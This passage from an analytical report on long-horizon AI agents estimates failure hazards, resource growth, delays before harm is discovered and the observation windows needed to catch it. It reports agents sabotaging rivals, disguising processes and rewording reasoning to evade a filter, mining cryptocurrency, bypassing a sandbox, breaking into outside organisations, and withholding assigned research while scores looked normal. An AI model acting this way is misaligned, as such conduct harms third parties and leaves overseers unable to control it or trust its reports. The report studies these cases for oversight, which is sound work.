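| Claude 4 Opus | — | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | — | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | — | 0.57 (0.27 to 1.05) |

All five intervals in the first release lie below 1, and so do three of the five in the second. But this result depends on which tasks are included. In an analysis of all pairs of runs in the second release, nine of ten frontier models had intervals below 1. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, dropping those with estimated times, none of the ten did.

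The test also depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm. Runs of the same task have to be independent. If a server fault ruins two runs that started together, their shared failure looks like a rising hazard, which is why Zhao relied on runs from different times. The mix of easy and hard tasks has to be the same at every length, and METR must not have chosen which tasks to repeat based on how earlier runs turned out. Single-run success has to follow METR's curve.

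The hardest assumption to accept is that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for three more hours. METR never ran the same task at two lengths. A four-hour task may be harder from its first minute. Failures would then increase faster than human time even if the hazard stayed constant during each run. *Beyond pass@1* has some evidence of this. The share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. For DeepSeek V3 it rose from 2% to 11%. If long tasks were just short tasks continued, those shares should have stayed about the same, unless the first subtasks were also bigger.

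### The same task at several lengths

Experiments that change only the length of a task avoid much of this problem. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, asked five models to repeat a simple operation, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. They varied the length of the string and counted an answer as correct only if every letter was right. A constant error rate failed to fit any of their 19 combinations of model and task, because accuracy always fell faster than it predicts. They describe the fall with the formula

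accuracy = e^(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1)),

where N is the number of steps, β₀ is the basic error rate and α measures how quickly the rate grows with length. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.03, accuracy is 81% at 50 steps and 15% at 100. A constant rate that gave 81% at 50 steps would give 65% at 100.

This is good evidence against a constant hazard in that setting, but the models wrote each answer in one go and had no tools to check it. The experiment also scored only whole answers, so it can't show whether errors became more frequent towards the end of the longer answers or were more frequent throughout. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn of a running-total task separately and found that accuracy fell as the task went on, partly through self-conditioning.

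*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) includes a task in which an agent uses tools to follow a hidden chain, inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of chains with 8 links. If it had the same chance of failing at each link, it would have succeeded on 76% of chains with 16 links, but it succeeded on 13%. All nine models in the study are old, and some are very small.

On Mittal's other tasks, a constant error rate described most of the results, but accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. That fall doesn't establish a rising hazard, because the hazard counts only runs that have had no failure so far, while accuracy per step also includes steps after a failure. An agent that gets an account balance wrong early may report wrong balances for the rest of the run without making a new mistake.

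Other evidence suggests that agents make their decisive mistakes early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs and find the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. If the risk of introducing a fault were constant and half of all runs failed, the median would be about 40%, so the risk may well fall during a run. However, these runs were short, and an annotator who knows that a run failed can easily read too much into an early step. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run, so a short run might contain the fault but end before its effect became visible.

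An agent can also carry errors from one day to the next. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a long counting task in which a wrong count in the model's history persisted until the experimenter stated the correct one. Thirty one-day runs that each start from a clean state leave out errors that persist across days. A thirty-day run would resemble them more closely if the harness correctly restated the important facts every morning.

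To settle the question, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. They could give an agent a copy of a company's software and a fixed queue of requests, then do separate groups of runs lasting one, three, ten and thirty days. Each short run would then be comparable to the start of the longer ones. Zhao suggests nesting tasks this way and planting errors to see whether they cause more errors or the agent recovers.

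If 1% of runs failed on the first day, twenty 30-day runs would have about two failures on average if the hazard fell over time (k = 0.7), five if it stayed constant (k = 1), and sixteen if it rose steeply (k = 1.5). Twenty runs would therefore be enough to detect a steep rise, but not to distinguish a constant hazard from a falling one.

### Tasks that succeed and still do harm

All of these hazards concern failing a task, but an agent can also do harm while completing one. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks. In one, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and an agent might also comment on an internal ticket that the user never mentioned. Of the runs that achieved their goal, 12.8% included a change the user had not authorised. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the goal automatically counted as achieved and any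 change made before asking a clarifying question counted as a violation. For clear requests, the share was 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often an agent that completes a task also makes an unauthorised change.

Success rates were also a poor guide to which model was safer. Gemini 3 Flash achieved the most goals (95.5%) and made unauthorised changes in 12.4% of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved 85.6% of goals and made such changes in 5.5% of runs. The study measured whether changes were authorised, and many unauthorised changes may be harmless.

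*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline customer-service runs in which GPT-5 earned full marks but an AI judge flagged a procedural violation. Thirty of the runs did contain violations, such as offering compensation that the airline's policy did not allow.

The hazard of harm can also change over time differently from the hazard of failure. An agent that keeps succeeding for thirty days has more time to do damage than one that gives up on day 2. In the billing example, a record of task success would show nothing wrong with the run. Zhao's estimates of k are based only on whether each run succeeded, so none of them measures k for harm.

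## Do agents gradually acquire more resources than their task needs?

There is little evidence that agents slowly and deliberately gather more resources than their tasks need. In the known cases, the agents either took something quickly because it helped with the task, or used too much by accident. Slow growth is still worth guarding against, because it can happen unintentionally and a daily alarm can miss it.

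A resource is anything an agent can use to act. Computing time and money are gone once the agent uses them, but storage, running processes (active programs) and credentials, such as passwords and access keys, can stay with the agent after the task ends. A database password that an agent picks up on day 2 and never uses does no harm by itself, but anyone who takes control of the agent on day 9 also gets the password.

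It is hard to say how many resources a task needs. An agent that rents ten machines for one hour instead of one machine for ten hours has not necessarily taken too much. Resources are most clearly excessive when the agent had no permission to take them, when they did nothing for the task, or when the agent kept them after the task ended.

### Why more resources are useful

Well before today's agents existed, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power, money or access. A capable planner therefore has a reason to collect them. This is called the *instrumental argument* because the resources are a means to some other goal.

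That reason is stronger the more time the agent is given. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one machine, and an agent could spend five hours getting access to a second machine. The job would then take 55 hours in total, a saving of 45 hours. For a two-hour job, getting the second machine would raise the total from two hours to six. Tests made up of short runs could therefore miss resource acquisition that would occur in longer ones.

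But the argument shows only that resources are useful, not that a particular agent will seek them. The agent may plan badly, or its training may have taught it to stay within limits. Training could also teach an agent to seek more resources. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) explains that Anthropic has a Claude model review the simulated tasks used to train new models, looking for tasks that reward the pursuit of power or resources as a means to an end. thezvi approves of the check but points out that it assumes models will do each task in the intended way. A task that looks harmless could still reward a shortcut that nobody foresaw. The check also examines what training encourages, so it can't show what agents do in long runs.

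### Loops and poor cleanup

An agent can also use more and more resources without planning to. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents. The agents ran around the clock on their own virtual machines, using OpenClaw, an open-source harness that handles messaging and scheduling. When researchers told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering emails it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. Refining the instruction took several days, and the final version limited the agent to unread emails.

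A loop like this can grow slowly and steadily by accident. Suppose five new emails arrive each morning, and an agent checks its inbox every 30 minutes and replies to every email there, including those it has already answered. It sends 240 replies on the first day, 480 on the second and 2,400 on the tenth, for a total of 13,200 over the ten days.

Shapira and colleagues list uncontrolled resource consumption among the failures they observed, but participants deliberately tried to exhaust the agents' resources, and the study was not designed to estimate how often failures occur. A more informative finding is that the agents rarely scheduled anything unless their owners told them to, and usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. They did this although they could schedule their own future work, rewrite their own instructions, and use the command line without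 restriction. This is evidence against the idea that agents will expand whenever they have the means, but it is weak because the study lasted only two weeks and scheduled tasks often failed until a software update partway through.

An agent can also cause damage when it cleans up its jobs. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these suddenly deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted others by mistake, but it can't confirm this because monitoring did not cover the agents. Leaving its own jobs running would have wasted computing time but would not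 have destroyed anyone else's work.

### Fights over shared machines

Some agents have taken control of shared resources to finish their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a case that the company found while monitoring its own use of Mythos 5. Several agents were supposed to solve maths problems separately, but a fault in the harness sometimes started them in the same directory, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many killed the others' processes and tried to protect their own. They disguised process names, launched decoys and wrote background scripts to kill duplicates. Some also changed the wording of their reasoning because they wrongly assumed that a keyword filter was shutting them down.

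The agents' actions served their task, since an agent can't solve anything once its process has ended. But the conflict began with a setup error, and the company saw only this one instance. Anthropic's automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts also found no sign of unexpected coherent goals. This is more reassuring about sudden, obvious power-seeking than about a slow build-up of resources, because a reviewer who looks at transcripts one at a time could miss small increases from one to the next.

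Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately created a similar conflict. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language on a shared machine. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

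All the models soon began to sabotage their rivals. They disabled accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. The sabotage grew more aggressive during the run but did not always continue. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent locked the others out and then restored their access. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were settled within two hours. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled.

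This is good evidence that agents will seize control of a machine when something blocks their task. It is much weaker evidence that they take more than they need, because the three tasks were incompatible, so only one agent could succeed. The growth also took hours at most, and in most runs with Mythos 5 the agents stopped fighting and reached an agreement.

In another of the company's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or more than 20,000 requests per accepted job. Each agent's approach was sensible for its own goal, since a program that asks more often is more likely to get the next free slot, but the requests became excessive because all the agents did the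 same thing.

Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choice in the same situation, and expects this to cause sudden shortages when those copies share resources. A company with many similar agents may therefore see its resource use jump within minutes, even if no single agent takes much.

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The case that looks most like resource-seeking for its own sake comes from Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about training an agent model called ROME, describes a burst of security violations that the company's firewall flagged from its training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but then found that the times of the alerts matched training episodes in which the agent was using tools and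 running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself.

The agent mined cryptocurrency on graphics chips meant for training. It also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the company's network that lets an outside computer send commands back in. Neither action was requested in a prompt or required for the tasks.

The alerts came in a burst and then recurred irregularly over several training runs, which doesn't look like steady growth. However, the account omits how much computing power the agent diverted and whether it earned any money, so growth within an episode remains possible.

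The agent's purpose is even less clear. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. But a resource is instrumental only if it serves some further goal, and the paper describes no attempt to spend the proceeds. The agent may have been pursuing money as a means to some goal, or it may have been reproducing mining commands from its training data. Researchers could distinguish these by checking whether the agent kept the proceeds and later tried to use them. The incident shows that an agent can take computing power without being asked, which is serious, but it doesn't show that the agent planned to accumulate it.

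### Access, accounts and money

Agents have also acquired access because a task seemed to require it. During one capability test, Mythos 5 lacked permission to change the files it had to edit. It added a script to a system file. The next time someone with full administrator rights loaded that file, the script would give the model access and then delete itself. Anthropic reports that the model told the user what it had done. This was a single step towards finishing the task, but if an administrator had loaded the file a month later, the script would have granted the permission then, when the agent was no longer working.

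ai.rud.is describes a more dangerous example from the UK AI Security Institute, which removed the usual safeguards from several models and gave them internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real targets. In the worst case, an agent registered accounts through Tor, a network that hides where users are, to get its malicious code into an open-source project. It used a second account to make the change look approved. The accounts were tools for the attack, and the agent obtained them as it needed them.

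Money is the least documented of these resources. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) asks how one of the company's models tried to get funds and how close it came to succeeding. It is unclear from the question alone whether the money would have helped with the task or whether the model tried more than once.

### How to test for slow growth

None of these cases shows an agent building up a surplus over days or weeks, and the experiments on shared machines and job queues were not designed to detect one. A better test would give an agent the same amount of work every day for a month, so its needs stayed constant, and record everything it held each evening. Extra storage, processes and access rights would be easy to obtain in every run but would speed up the work in only half of them.

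If holdings grew equally in both halves, poor cleanup would be the likely cause. If they grew mainly in the half where they helped, the agent would probably be acquiring them for a purpose. Restarting the harness every night would be a further check, because a restart removes leftover processes, and an agent acquiring them for a purpose would have to create them again.

### Why a daily limit misses gradual growth

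Suppose an agent's computing costs start at $100 a day and rise by 2% each day. The company has an alarm that goes off if costs rise by more than 5% from one day to the next. After n days of growth, the daily cost is

100 × 1.02^n dollars,

which is $594 after 90 days, almost six times the starting level. The alarm never goes off.

| Day | Cost that day | Rise since the day before | Total so far | Total at a constant $100 a day |
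|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | — | $100 | $100 |
| 31 | $181 | 2% | $4,238 | $3,100 |
| 52 | $275 | 2% | $9,002 | $5,200 |
| 91 | $594 | 2% | $25,310 | $9,100 |

If the company had planned to spend $100 a day for 90 days and capped the running total at $9,000, the agent would have hit the cap on day 52. The company could have found the problem earlier by comparing the total with the plan every day. A warning set at 20% over plan would have been triggered on day 19, when the agent was spending $143 a day.

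Lowering the daily alarm to 1% would catch this agent too, but ordinary costs often vary by more than that, so the alarm would go off constantly. The alarm compares each day only with the day before, so every increase becomes part of the next day's normal level. With a 5% threshold, an agent whose costs rose by 4.9% a day would be spending 74 times as much after 90 days without setting it off. A limit on single purchases doesn't limit total spending either, because an agent that may spend up to $50 without approval can make a thousand $50 purchases. Doctors avoid this problem with the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin by limiting the patient's lifetime total as well as each dose.

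For things an agent keeps, such as storage or access keys, the company should cap the amount held at any one time. If storage grew by 2% a day, a cap at twice the starting amount would take effect after 36 days.

A cap on resource use works only if it counts everything. The agents that started with their permission checks off on Anthropic's cluster were outside monitoring, so a limit on the first agent alone might not have counted what they used. At Alibaba, if the chips were already fully busy, mining would have replaced training without raising total use. The firewall caught the mining because the network traffic looked abnormal. Companies therefore need to check what their agents use resources for as well as how much they use, especially when the total looks normal. A cap can also stop an agent whose costs are rising for a good reason, such as a growing number of customers. Dividing the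 total by the work completed would help distinguish this growth from waste.

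## How long do harms from agents go unnoticed in practice?

In the best-documented incidents, people took from a few days to about four months to discover what an agent had done or to identify the agent as the cause. The harm usually came within minutes or hours, but in the billing example the faulty code did nothing for 37 days before it cost anyone money.

| What the agents did | Action to harm | Harm to discovery | Who found it |
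|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted PocketOS's database | Nine seconds | Apparently short | PocketOS |
| Published an OpenAI result against instructions | Immediate | Short, but OpenAI gives no figure | OpenAI |
| Refused part of a research task at Anthropic | Immediate | 3 days | A person who read the agents' notes |
| Broke into Hugging Face | Minutes | 2 to 5 days, and 9 days until OpenAI knew its agents had done it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
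| Sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | No known harm | 72 days after the tip | Anthropic |
| Broke into three organisations during Anthropic's tests | Within the same run | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Flooded the code library RubyGems with malicious packages | Hours at most | About a day, and four months until anyone publicly identified the agents | RubyGems, then outside researchers |

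### Harms that people noticed quickly

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. According to the Australian Computer Society, a coding agent was doing a routine task for the company when its credentials didn't match. It responded by deleting a storage volume that held both the live database and the latest backups, which took nine seconds. The newest remaining backup was three months old, and rental companies were missing their recent bookings until the hosting provider recovered the newer data. A confirmation step before the deletion might have prevented the loss, but watching the agent for another two months would have made no difference.

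Harm can last even when it is noticed quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only in the company's chat system, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly. Its sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, should have blocked the upload, but the model found a way around the restriction after an hour of trying. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

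OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed this kind of failure. Earlier models gave up at the same obstacle, so a half-hour test of this task would have shown no difference between them and the new model. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews a run as a whole and can pause it.

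OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end, but it timed out before it ran, so its low rating evidently depended partly on luck.

On 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since then. The same day, its staff found evidence that agents in its security tests had broken into another company nine days earlier.

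### Quick to notice, slow to trace

That other company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and searched for answers to their test. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first theft of secrets from Hugging Face to 11 July, three minutes after an agent uploaded the file that caused it. The intrusion continued until 13 July.

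Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days through its own AI-assisted monitoring. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not know which model had powered it. The next day, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data.

OpenAI found the connection partly by chance. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer to learn that they were responsible.

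A Reuters story from July, published in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, first reported that OpenAI had taken at least a week to notice the hacking. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. The dates OpenAI published in August support the story's main claim, since they put nine days between the first theft and the discovery.

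Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs well before the harm. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in the same kind of security test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, the company paused the tests, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Staff had observed the behaviour without understanding how serious it was, so more observation alone would not have been enough.

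The gap between noticing an attack and learning its source was even longer at RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language. Agents began flooding it with malicious packages on 11 May, and its security team was fighting the attack by the next day. RubyGems closed registration for four days to stop it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*. Nobody publicly connected the attack with OpenAI until 11 September, when *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) presented evidence from the packages. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own and said they had used RubyGems to reach the internet for harmless research tasks.

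The agents had done little to hide their origin. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or author field, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogged about the findings, suggested that OpenAI had stayed silent either because it could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face incident, or because it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. Two people familiar with the matter supported the first explanation in another Reuters story, The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, saying that OpenAI's employees learned of the company's responsibility only from the outside researchers.

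In the RubyGems incident, the agents also tried to steal users' access keys, and Kitts and colleagues could not establish whether they succeeded. A stolen key causes no harm until someone uses it, so this is one of the few ways these incidents could still cause harm later.

The same Reuters story describes an earlier attempt on Hugging Face. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses, starting about four months earlier, on 13 May. There is no evidence that they got into the site itself. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers say the probing went further than the company described.

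### Found only when someone looked

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through the records of 141,006 runs of its security tests, prompted by the Hugging Face disclosure about OpenAI's intrusions. In six runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

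The search began on 23 July, and Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. For the earliest cases, about three months had passed before anyone looked. The length of the delay therefore mostly reflects when Anthropic decided to check, and is little evidence of how well the harm was hidden.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody had checked sooner. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random 10% of the runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.9^6), and a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance.

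thezvi takes the episode as a reason to doubt Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. The objection is fair for the tests, where the monitoring had an obvious gap. It is weaker for the company's internal coding agents, which Anthropic monitored more widely.

The false police tip also came from an automated process that nobody was following closely. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the site's form as if it were a possible witness. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

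Anthropic discovered on 28 September that its AI model had sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police 72 days earlier, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They were unlikely to find the problem themselves, because the tip had gone to spam and looked like any other unwanted message. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) confirms that the tip never reached investigators. If it had, any harm would have come later, when a detective spent time on it or suspected the wrong person.

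At Anthropic, agents also withheld work for three days while their supervisors saw normal results. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, describes several Claude agents that shared a notebook. They were looking for training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misbehave, as part of research into preventing such attacks. One agent was uneasy about the work, so it decided to stop looking for new methods and only refine existing ones, and recorded this in the notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same.

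The automatic scores still looked normal, but after three days someone thought progress was slow, opened the notebook and found the agents' explanation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also reports that a manual review caught the refusal three days later. The harm was small, but it is the clearest example here of a cumulative harm, since each day added to the lost work. If the agents hadn't written down their reasons, the supervisors would have known only that the project was slow, and research projects are often slow for other reasons.

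### What the known cases leave out

The short delays between action and harm in these cases don't show that late harm is rare. A deleted database is obvious, and its owner knows which agent was working at the time. A billing fault that appears months after a run looks like an ordinary software fault, and the company may never connect it with an agent. Faults in code can stay hidden for years, but the table includes no incidents of that kind.

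Recent records also over-represent harms that people find quickly, just as the known vulnerabilities in year-old code include only those that surface within a year. Suppose agents cause ten harms a month that people notice within a day, and ten a month that take a year to notice on average, with a constant chance of discovery each day. After six months, agents have caused 60 of each. People know about almost all of the quick ones but only about 13 of the slow ones, so 82% of the known harms are quick to notice, compared with half of all harms.

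The longest delay in the table is about four months, partly because most of these incidents happened in the spring and summer of 2026. More incidents that take a long time to notice will be discovered later. Willison asked in September how many similar incidents were still undiscovered, and within days Reuters reported the earlier probing of Hugging Face. Engadget also describes more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents made to a German wiki, apparently in May, which researchers revealed only in September.

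The cases also can't show how often agents cause harm, because there is usually no count of all the runs that could have done so. Anthropic's review is a rare exception, with six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But the rate depends on which records are counted. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a much larger search that raised the number of incidents from three to four. That changes the rate from one incident per 47,000 runs to one per 120 million transcripts.

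Neither rate applies directly to a company that uses agents for everyday work. Anthropic's incidents happened in security tests in which models had instructions to break into computers and ran without the safeguards of its public products. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during such a test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. But Anthropic kept records of its tests and could search them months later. A company that deletes its agents' records after 30 days could not have found the April intrusions in July, and it might find no incidents in its own history for that reason alone.

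## How long should the observation window be for a given horizon?

The observation window depends on both the granted horizon and the onset delay, but for runs of up to a few weeks, the onset delay usually matters more. If the harm from an agent's work tends to appear weeks later, a one-day run needs almost as long a window as a ten-day run.

No company or researcher appears to have published a rule for choosing the window. The formula below is only an illustration derived from a few simple assumptions, and the delays in the examples, such as an average of 20 days, are invented.

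### A window for late harm

Suppose the agent works for its full granted horizon of H days and is equally likely to take a harmful action at any moment of the run. Suppose also that the delay between a harmful action and the harm appearing follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m days, so a harm that has not yet appeared has the same chance of appearing on each new day. The share of harms that have not yet appeared t days after the action is then e^(−t/m). If m is 20 days, that share is 61% after ten days and 22% after thirty.

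The owner watches the system until day W, counted from the start of the run. By then, an action on day s has had W − s days to cause its harm, so the chance that the harm is still hidden is e^(−(W − s)/m). Averaging this over every s from 0 to H gives

share hidden on day W = (m/H) · (1 − e^(−H/m)) · e^(−(W − H)/m).

The first two factors together are the share still hidden when the run ends, and the third shrinks that share with each further day. To see a share q of the harms, the owner needs the hidden share to fall to 1 − q, which happens on day

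W = H + m · ln[(m/H)(1 − e^(−H/m)) / (1 − q)].

For a ten-day run with m = 20, 79% of the harms are still hidden when the agent stops. To see 90% of them, the owner has to wait another 20 × ln(7.9), or 41 days, for the hidden share to fall to 10%. The window is therefore 51 days from the start of the run.

The formula works only if W is at least H. When a run lasts more than about ten times the average delay, at least 90% of its harms appear before it ends. The owner should still keep watching after the run ends, because the agent's last actions have had almost no time to cause harm.

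Shorter runs have a milder version of this problem. For a sixty-day run the formula gives 83 days, which leaves only 23 days for anything the agent did at the very end, and almost a third of the harms from those last actions would still be hidden. A stricter rule gives the last action as good a chance of discovery as the formula gives the average one:

W = H + m · ln[1 / (1 − q)].

If q is 90%, the second term is the 90th percentile of the delay, which is 46 days when m is 20. This rule suits an agent that prepares its changes for weeks and deploys them all on the last day.

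The table gives the observation window, in days, needed to see 90% of the harms. The last column assumes that delays lengthen with the run, so that m is always twice H.

| Granted horizon | Average action, m = 20 | Last action, m = 20 | Average action, m = 2H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 47 | 47 | 5 |
| 10 days | 51 | 56 | 51 |
| 30 days | 63 | 76 | 154 |
| 60 days | 83 | 106 | 308 |

With a fixed delay, making the run sixty times as long less than doubles the window for the average action and slightly more than doubles it for the last action. For short runs, each extra day of work adds only about half a day to the window for the average action, because that action takes place in the middle of the run. By comparison, raising the share of harms observed from 90% to 99% adds another 46 days, whatever the length of the run.

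In the last column, the window is always about 5.1 times the run. Delays could plausibly grow in proportion to run length. An agent with one day may fix a form that customers use the next morning, while an agent with two months may replace an accounting system that nobody tests fully until the end of the year. In the study that traced 95 failed runs back to their first fault, the median gap between fault and visible failure was 67% of the run, which is a little evidence for this. But those gaps could not be longer than the runs, so they are not evidence about harm that appears after a run ends.

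If the delay is fixed at 20 days, a window five times as long as the run would be far too short for a one-day run and more than three times too long for a sixty-day run. A company that has only allowed ten-day runs can't tell which of the two assumptions fits its agents, because both give a window of 51 days for a run of that length. It would need to compare delays from runs of different lengths.

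### Delays that follow a calendar

Many software harms occur on a date that could have been known in advance. The faulty billing code, for example, had no effect until the quarter closed. If an agent were equally likely to make that change on any day of the quarter, the delay would be between 0 and about 90 days, with an average of 45. Observing for 90 days after the last change would catch every fault of this kind. If the delay were instead exponential with the same average, even a 104-day window would miss a tenth of the harms.

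An owner who knows the job schedule can therefore do better than the formula by listing the jobs that run rarely, such as quarterly billing, the annual tax report and the renewal of access keys, and keeping the window open until each has run once after the agent's last change. For the tax report, that might take a year. Running it early on a copy of the system would take an afternoon, but would miss harms that depend on what customers or attackers do.

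A mixture of quick and slow harms causes a different problem. Suppose 90% of harms take 10 days on average and the other 10% take 110 days. The overall average is still 20 days, but the number of days after an action by which a given share of its harms has appeared changes:

| Share of harms | All delays average 20 days | 90% average 10 days, 10% average 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46 | 35 |
| 95% | 60 | 77 |
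| 99% | 92 | 253 |

With the mixture, the owner sees 90% of the harms sooner, but almost three quarters of the harms still hidden after 35 days belong to the slow group, as do nearly all of those still hidden after 60 days. An owner who looks only at the 90% figure could easily conclude that the window is longer than necessary. If the slow harms are also the most serious, as a slow leak of customer data might be, a target of 90% of all harms is the wrong one, and the owner should set a separate window for the slow group.

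Compounding errors also lengthen the window, because they make harmful actions more likely later in a run. If the chance of a harmful action rises steadily from zero on the first day, the window for a sixty-day run grows from 83 to 90 days. The stricter rule already covers this small increase.

These windows cover only the time until the harm appears, but the owner still has to notice it. If the delay before noticing is also exponentially distributed, with a mean of 10 days, the window for the ten-day run grows from 51 to about 65 days.

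### Estimating the delay

To estimate m, a company can trace each past incident to the action that caused it and count the days in between. The plain average of those delays is too low, because the latest harms are missing from it. If it watches for c days after each action, the average delay it sees is

m − c / (e^(c/m) − 1).

If the true average delay is 20 days and the company watches for 30, it sees 78% of the harms. The average delay of those harms is only 11.4 days, because the window misses the later ones. If the company took 11.4 days as the true average, it would calculate that 26 days are enough to see 90% of harms and wrongly conclude that its 30-day window was already longer than necessary.

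The company could correct for this by solving the formula for m, but the correction needs many incidents. If the true average were 100 days instead of 20, the average delay observed within the 30-day watch would be 14.3 days instead of 11.4, and it would stay below 15 however long the true average was. With ten incidents on record, the observed average has a standard error of about 2.6 days, so the company could not reliably tell an m of 20 from an m of 100. It would need to watch for 46 days after an action if m were 20, and for 230 days if m were 100.

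If a type of harm always appears after the observation window closes, no correction can account for it. A company that has never followed a run for more than 60 days would have the same records whether or not its agents also cause harms that take 90 days to appear. The only remedy is to follow some runs for much longer than seems necessary. Suppose the company starts 300 runs a year, picks 30 at random and follows those for a full year. If 5% of runs cause some harm within the year that the usual window would miss, there is a 79% chance that the company will find such a harm in at least one of the 30. The selection has to be random, because a company that follows only the runs it already worries about will mostly learn about the harms it already expects.

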